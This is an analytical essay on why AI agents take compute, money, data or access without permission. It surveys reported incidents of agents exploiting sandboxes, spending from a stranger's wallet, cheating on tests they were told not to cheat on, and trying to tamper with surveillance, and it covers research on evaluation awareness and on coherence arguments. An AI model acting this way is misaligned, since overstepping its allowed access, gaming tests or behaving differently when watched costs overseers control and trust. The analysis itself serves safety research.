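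Training on tasks that an agent can't complete legitimately is especially likely to teach this behavior. Suppose a model trained with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, attempts such a task eight times and succeeds only once, by unauthorized means. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the update strengthens the successful attempt with a weight of about 2.6 and weakens each of the others with a weight of about 0.4. Those seven may include attempts in which the model honestly reported that it was stuck. If half the attempts had succeeded, each success would have had a weight of only 1. OpenAI doesn't say that it used GRPO, but any method that rewards only success would also favor the unauthorized attempt. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks but can't guarantee, at the scale of its training, that every task has an intended solution.

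This is the mechanism that pretraining lacks. In these tasks, the willingness to use unauthorized means changed the reward, and training reinforced it.

### More reasoning, more risk

OpenAI gave the agents on ExploitGym different amounts of reasoning, some far beyond what its products allow. Agents that could reason more were more likely to use the message board, and some took greater risks as they went on. When a task was impossible, extra reasoning only gave the agent more time to look for other ways to pass. Such an agent could still have reason to take resources despite having plenty of compute, contrary to what people sometimes expect.

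However, the finding doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a model more inclined to take resources. An agent with a larger budget also runs for longer, so it has more chances to come across the board. If every agent had a constant 1% chance per hour of finding it, about 10% would find it within ten hours and just over half within three days. Harder tasks also require more reasoning and give an agent a stronger incentive to cheat. To separate these effects, researchers could compare agents that had the same task and running time but reasoned different amounts before each action.

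### The cases and the five conditions

The oracle argument requires a system that pursues accuracy, would be more accurate with more compute, considers actions other than answering, looks far enough ahead to count the benefit, and expects a good enough chance of success. Every agent here considered other actions because its task required them. The table compares the cases on the other four conditions, replacing "compute" with whatever resource the agent took.

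| Case | Apparent goal | Did the resource help? | When it would pay off | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, time | Finish an experiment | It would have, if time was the only obstacle | Same experiment | Probably good |
| Opus 4.6, compute | Pass the task | Yes | Same task | Good, at no cost |
| ROME, compute | Unknown | Not with any known task | Unclear | Unknown |
| Research model, money | Get an app running | Yes, it paid the required fees | Same task | Unclear until it found a wallet |
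| OpenAI models, data | Complete a research task | Plausibly | Same task | Unknown |
| Mythos 5, influence | Pass a hacking test | Unclear | Once the maintainer responded | Unknown |
| Hugging Face agents, access | Get a passing score | No, though they thought it might | Days later, or after their own runs had ended | Poor |

The cases fit the first condition worst. None of them clearly involves a system that pursued accuracy for its own sake, and in the best-documented case the agents already had the correct answers. The agents that looked up public data may have been an exception, but less is known about their motives.

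In most of the cases, the agent benefited within the same task, so the condition about the horizon was easy to meet. Designing a system to care only about its current task would not have removed the incentive in those cases. The Hugging Face agents looked further ahead, and some of them did work that could only benefit others after their own runs had ended.

The last condition is also easier to meet for an agent with an impossible task. The oracle in the earlier calculation risked losing a fairly good answer if its attempt failed. An agent that expects a score of zero loses nothing if a failed attempt also scores zero, so any chance of success, however small, makes trying worthwhile. This could explain why the agents spent days on an attack that they often couldn't connect to their own tasks. It also means that an agent can meet this condition without being very capable, if its operator gives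 it a task it can't do and doesn't penalize what it tries.

### How many cases there are

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and used some deception. The list covers many kinds of misconduct, so the total is not a count of cases in which agents took resources without permission.

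It also doesn't show how common such behavior is. METR took 18 of the cases from its own capability evaluations, choosing those it found most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents that an AI model searched for incidents described in enough detail, and companies supplied the last two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, so a company that publishes more about its models will seem to have worse ones. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and it says that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't notice or disclose. It also doesn't give the total number of runs, which is needed to calculate a rate.

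OpenAI's public tracker listed 19 incidents by mid-October, according to Grigera Naón. Such reporting is largely voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover events like these. Even companies that want to report every incident can report only those they find. OpenAI found the spending from the stranger's wallet only by going back through old runs.

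## Wrong assumption about design, or too little capability

The incidents of 2026 rule out the simplest version of the design explanation, that a program trained to continue text and please graders will never take anything it wasn't given. They also suggest a third explanation, that what a model takes may depend mainly on what its training rewarded, since OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for unauthorized shortcuts.

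Stated strictly, the three explanations make different predictions about how often models will take resources without permission.

| Explanation | As models become more capable | Equally capable models with different training |
|---|---|---|
| Capability was missing | Rates rise, whatever the training | Similar rates |
| The design assumption was wrong | Rates stay near zero | Rates near zero for all |
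| Training decides | Rates can rise or fall | Different rates |

Hardly anyone holds these views so strictly, and a simple formula shows how they could combine. Suppose an agent has many chances to take a resource that would help it. Let c be the share of those chances that it notices and is able to use, and let w be the share of these that it actually takes. An observer then sees

rate = c × w.

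Capability raises c. The capability explanation is that w was high all along, and chatbots seemed well behaved because c was low. The design explanation is that w is about zero, so c makes no difference. The training explanation is that developers push w up or down, often without meaning to.

Earlier tests provide some evidence on this. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models in *Instrumental Choices* was at least partly a difference in w, because GPT-5.5 understood the shortcut it refused to take. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one training run, but this is harder to use as evidence because training changes both capability and habits.

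### Must a capable system maximize utility?

The design explanation would be hard to defend if every sufficiently capable system had to be a utility maximizer. Yudkowsky argues for something close to this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He opens by asking why an AI should care about expected utility just because academics do, and answers that an agent with inconsistent preferences defeats itself.

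Arbital's *Coherence theorems* replaces Omohundro's driver going in circles with someone whose pizza preferences form a loop. This person swaps a slice of pineapple for onion, swaps the onion for mushroom, and then pays a penny to get the pineapple back. The strategy is "dominated", meaning that another strategy (here, keeping the slice) does better in one respect and worse in none.

The rest of the argument, like Omohundro's, is that a very capable machine would fix such flaws, come to look like an expected-utility maximizer, and therefore seek resources.

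Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the conclusion about resources doesn't follow. Take any system at all, and let h be everything that has happened to it so far. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A utility function can give the highest possible score to whatever the system does at every step. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function of this kind, and so does a chatbot that answers every question and never rents a server. We therefore can't tell whether a system will seek resources just from knowing that it maximizes *some* utility function. To predict that it will, we have to assume that its utility function is about how the world turns out, and the theorems don't require that. Shah agreed that people might well build systems that pursue outcomes, but thought this would follow from facts about people,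 not from the mathematics.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepted the argument as technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) defended the weaker claim in her title, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. By goal-directed behavior she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. Such a force could exist but be weak compared with everything else that shapes a model.

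A more recent answer to Shah appeals to training. If reinforcement learning grades a system on later results, going around in circles will score badly, even if some peculiar utility function ranks circles above everything else, so training will tend to remove such preferences. This is probably right, but the repaired coherence argument then depends on the grading rather than the theorem, which makes it a version of the training explanation. Pretraining puts no pressure on a system to lose these preferences, while rewarding an agent only for finishing its task puts a great deal of pressure on it.

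The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) disputes an earlier step in *There are no coherence theorems*. The theorem people usually have in mind comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Dominated strategies don't appear in the theorem. They do appear in some related theorems, but those either constrain only an agent's beliefs or assume completeness from the start. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks completeness in his version, which seems to be where the claim entered the AI literature.

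Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and might still prefer neither if a dollar were added to the egg. If they were exactly indifferent, the dollar would make them prefer the egg and the dollar, so they must have a gap in their preferences instead.

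Such a person might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. They can avoid this with a policy of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. They would then refuse the egg alone, because they have already given up the egg with the dollar. Thornley shows that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can see which trades are coming, this policy protects it from every trap of this kind and never makes it act against its preferences. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends all four axioms, but Thornley points out that its arguments for the other three assume completeness.

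Some defenders of coherence replied that Thornley had refuted a stricter claim than Yudkowsky made. On their reading, Yudkowsky claimed only that if an agent avoids hurting itself in some particular sense, we can view it as coherent in a corresponding sense. Thornley's argument doesn't refute that looser claim, but the claim is too loose to imply that an oracle will want more computers.

Thornley's point removes one reason to expect an oracle to seize resources, but a gap in the oracle's preferences is not a safeguard. An oracle might prefer 95% accuracy to 80% on its own computer, yet have no preference between 80% on its own computer and 95% on one that it has seized. Nobody could exploit it, and its preferences would not push it to seize the computer. They would not stop it either, since an agent facing a gap may choose arbitrarily.

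Chess programs show that a system can become very capable without considering a wider range of actions. Omohundro expected a chess robot to break into other machines. Chess programs have since become far better than any human, but they don't shut down other programs on the same computer to free up memory, because their search considers only chess moves. Training could still lead a chess program to gain resources. In a hypothetical case, a learning program searches so widely early in the game that the computer runs out of memory. The operating system closes some other programs, the chess program gets their memory and plays better, and training reinforces the wide search. The program would have gained resources without representing the other programs. The example illustrates that a narrow design limits the actions a system can plan more than it limits the behaviors training can reinforce.

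### What models prefer, and whether they act on it

Even if the theorems don't force capable systems to maximize utility, training might still produce maximizers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for signs of this in 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They made each model choose between many pairs of these, presenting each pair in both orders.

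They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The chance that a model chooses x over y is then

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better one set of averages predicts the model's choices, the closer the model comes to having a single utility function.

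The fit improved steadily with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a loop like the one with the pizza, whereas coin flips would produce loops in 25%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, and to valuing intermediate states for what they were likely to lead to. The same kind of reasoning about intermediate states would make computers attractive to an oracle. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

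This is evidence against a design explanation in which models have no consistent preferences. But what the models prefer doesn't fit the capability explanation either. Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI. The models moderately favored outcomes that gave power without coercion, and this didn't change with capability. More capable models opposed coercive power more strongly, though a few capable ones were exceptions. Quietly taking a few spare processors involves no physical force, so it is unclear which result applies.

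Critics questioned whether the method measures values at all. One found that GPT-4o mini would almost always choose to save a life when the options came in one order, and do the reverse when they were swapped. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders and argue that some models express indifference by always picking the same position. Critics also disputed the finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. According to *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika replied that such ratios come much closer to one when models reason before they answer. This is a large concession for the oracle argument, because agents that take resources do so after a great deal of reasoning. Mazeika also agreed that the models have no single utility function.

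*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding test, of amounts as well as rankings. If a model judges that someone would pay $200 for one hotel room and $150 for another, it should also judge that $50 would compensate that person for swapping the first for the second. Six models showed large, persistent inconsistencies for flights, apartments and hotels. However, the models were estimating another person's preferences, so the result doesn't directly concern their own.

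Consistent preferences also matter less if models don't act on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the ranking procedure with seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of the choices it had held back, but the preferred outcomes didn't work as incentives. *Do LLMs have desires*, which appears to describe the same experiment, looked for tasks on which models could try harder. Telling a model to give its absolute best effort improved its persuasive essays and translations but not its scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, apparently because the models already did their best on those. A model can evidently work as hard as it is able on checkable questions without being offered anything it prefers, which looks more like a habit from training than a calculation about rewards.

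### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Another way to look for a hidden goal is to ask whether a model goes wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave models each task at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance its error-incoherence. If a model pursued the wrong goal efficiently, its error should come mostly from bias, while the error of a "hot mess" should come mostly from variance.

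Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took. To account for harder questions needing more reasoning, they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. They concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

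This conclusion would support the design explanation, but the measure is a poor guide to danger. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a model that is right 90% of the time has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09. Its error-incoherence is therefore 90%, even though it nearly always does what it is trying to do. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes this objection with a model whose variance and bias are both tiny, and adds that in most of the experiments larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones. A reply from the Hot Mess paper's side accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experimental results would also fit an explanation unrelated to the models being tested.

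Hägele and colleagues also argue that systems that optimize a fixed goal are a vanishingly small share of possible systems of this general kind. The critic replies that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, yet developers train those all the time. Bengio's counting argument has the same weakness.

The Hugging Face agents are a better test than a multiple-choice exam, and they don't look like a hot mess, since hundreds of them worked toward the same end for days. Hägele and colleagues allow for such cases. They divide bias into two parts, how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what developers intended. They worry that the second part will come to dominate where developers specify objectives badly. The attack on Hugging Face looks like an example of the second part, because the agents competently and persistently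 pursued a passing score, which was not quite what anyone wanted.

### The case that capability was missing

Bostrom briefly stated the capability explanation when he wrote that a tool can find dangerous plans once its cognitive abilities are high enough. Gwern suggests that, to build a tool that capable, people would have to make it able to consider such creative plans in the first place. If so, developers can't count on building a tool that can solve very hard problems but can't see that a stranger's wallet would help.

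Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known recent case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *JDP reviews IABIED*, they argue that it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to predict what a superintelligent agent will prefer after training and self-modification have changed it, and that few of the preferences it could end up with include caring about humans. Capability matters because it brings new options. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet, energy-rich food, and once people knew enough chemistry, they made sweeteners with no calories. The taste hadn't changed, but nobody could have predicted those sweeteners from the behavior of early humans. An AI could likewise behave well while it has few options, then behave badly once it can do almost anything.

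The argument is coherent but difficult to test. Critics complain that the book relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute. A fall in the rate at which models take resources is weak evidence against the argument, because models don't yet have the decisive options. For the same reason, the incidents of 2026 support it less than they might seem to.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with about 90% of the book but disputes some of its steps, according to *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of 2025 essays, he attributes much of language models' mild behavior to how they learn. They get most of their abilities by imitating people, who mostly ask before they take things. Byrnes expects a later kind of AI, more like the brain, to learn mainly from the consequences of its actions and to be ruthless by default. On this view,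 the early writers correctly described a kind of system that nobody has built yet. His position therefore combines the capability and design explanations, and also implies that more reinforcement learning should make language models less mild.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, also treats motives and capability as separate. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she compares the agents to students who steal an answer key, then search for the surveillance footage that might expose them and try to replace it. She calls concentrating only on securing the test environment a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look for whatever holes remain.

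Cotra also wrote, as a personal opinion, that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was referring to how many agents were involved and how cooperative, ambitious and deceptive they were. Most of these concern what the agents were trying to do rather than what they could do, so her reading doesn't support the strict capability explanation. In terms of the formula, she expects c to keep rising and concludes that developers have to lower w. She proposes a new science and minimum standards to stop models from being motivated to cheat, which makes sense only if training can change those motives.

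### Newer Claude models in the same sandbox

Giving successive models the same opportunities is the clearest way to separate the effects of capability from those of training. Anthropic did this in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment). Help Net Security reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for the newer Mythos 5.2.

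If capability had been the only thing missing, Mythos 5.2 should have done this at least as often as Mythos 5. The formula gives a rough idea of how much its willingness must have fallen. To reach a rate of 39%, Mythos 5 must have been able to get out in at least 39% of scenarios, and must have done so in at least 39% of those where it could. If Mythos 5.2 was at least as able, it took at most

0.031 / 0.39 ≈ 8%

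of the chances it had. Its willingness therefore fell from at least 39% to at most about 8%, while its skill at finding security flaws improved.

The strict design explanation fails here too, because a rate of 39% isn't near zero. The results fit the training explanation best, but they don't show which change in training was responsible or whether Anthropic had trained the newer models on similar scenarios. If it had, the improvement might not extend to very different situations.

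An earlier comparison supports the same conclusion. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated in 3.8% of cases when operating a computer through its graphical interface after being told not to cheat. Opus 4.6 cheated in 31.6% of cases, despite its clean record in *Instrumental Choices*.

Some comparisons favor the older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates its alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". This doesn't necessarily mean its motives are worse, because Sonnet 5 is also better at working as an agent, and a more capable model can do more harm even if it is no more willing to do so.

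Evaluation awareness is a more serious difficulty because it could reverse the conclusion. More capable models are probably better at recognizing tests. If they behave well whenever they recognize one, then as capability grows, misbehavior would become rarer in tests but stay as common or become more common elsewhere. The capability explanation could then be true even though the sandbox results seem to refute it.

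Suppose Mythos 5.2 still left the sandbox as often as Mythos 5 when it didn't recognize a scenario as a test, but never when it did. It would then have to recognize about 92% of the scenarios as tests for the rate to fall from 39% to 3.1%. This is plausible, since a pre-release version tested by the UK AI Security Institute considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

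However, a model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always act differently. Anthropic found that this suspicion had shaped a concrete choice in only 43% of its audit transcripts. If it had prevented every violation in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, the violation rate without it would be about 5.4%, still far below 39%. This is only a rough check because the figures come from different tests, but it suggests that most of the fall is real.

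Records of ordinary use are less open to this problem, since real work looks less like a test. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1, the model between the two, found violations in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and that these were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any independent goal. An outside partner did see Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. We can't compare the 0.01% figure with 3.1%, because most ordinary requests give a model nothing worth taking. A fairer comparison would count only the times in real use when a model was stuck and something it had no permission to take would have helped.
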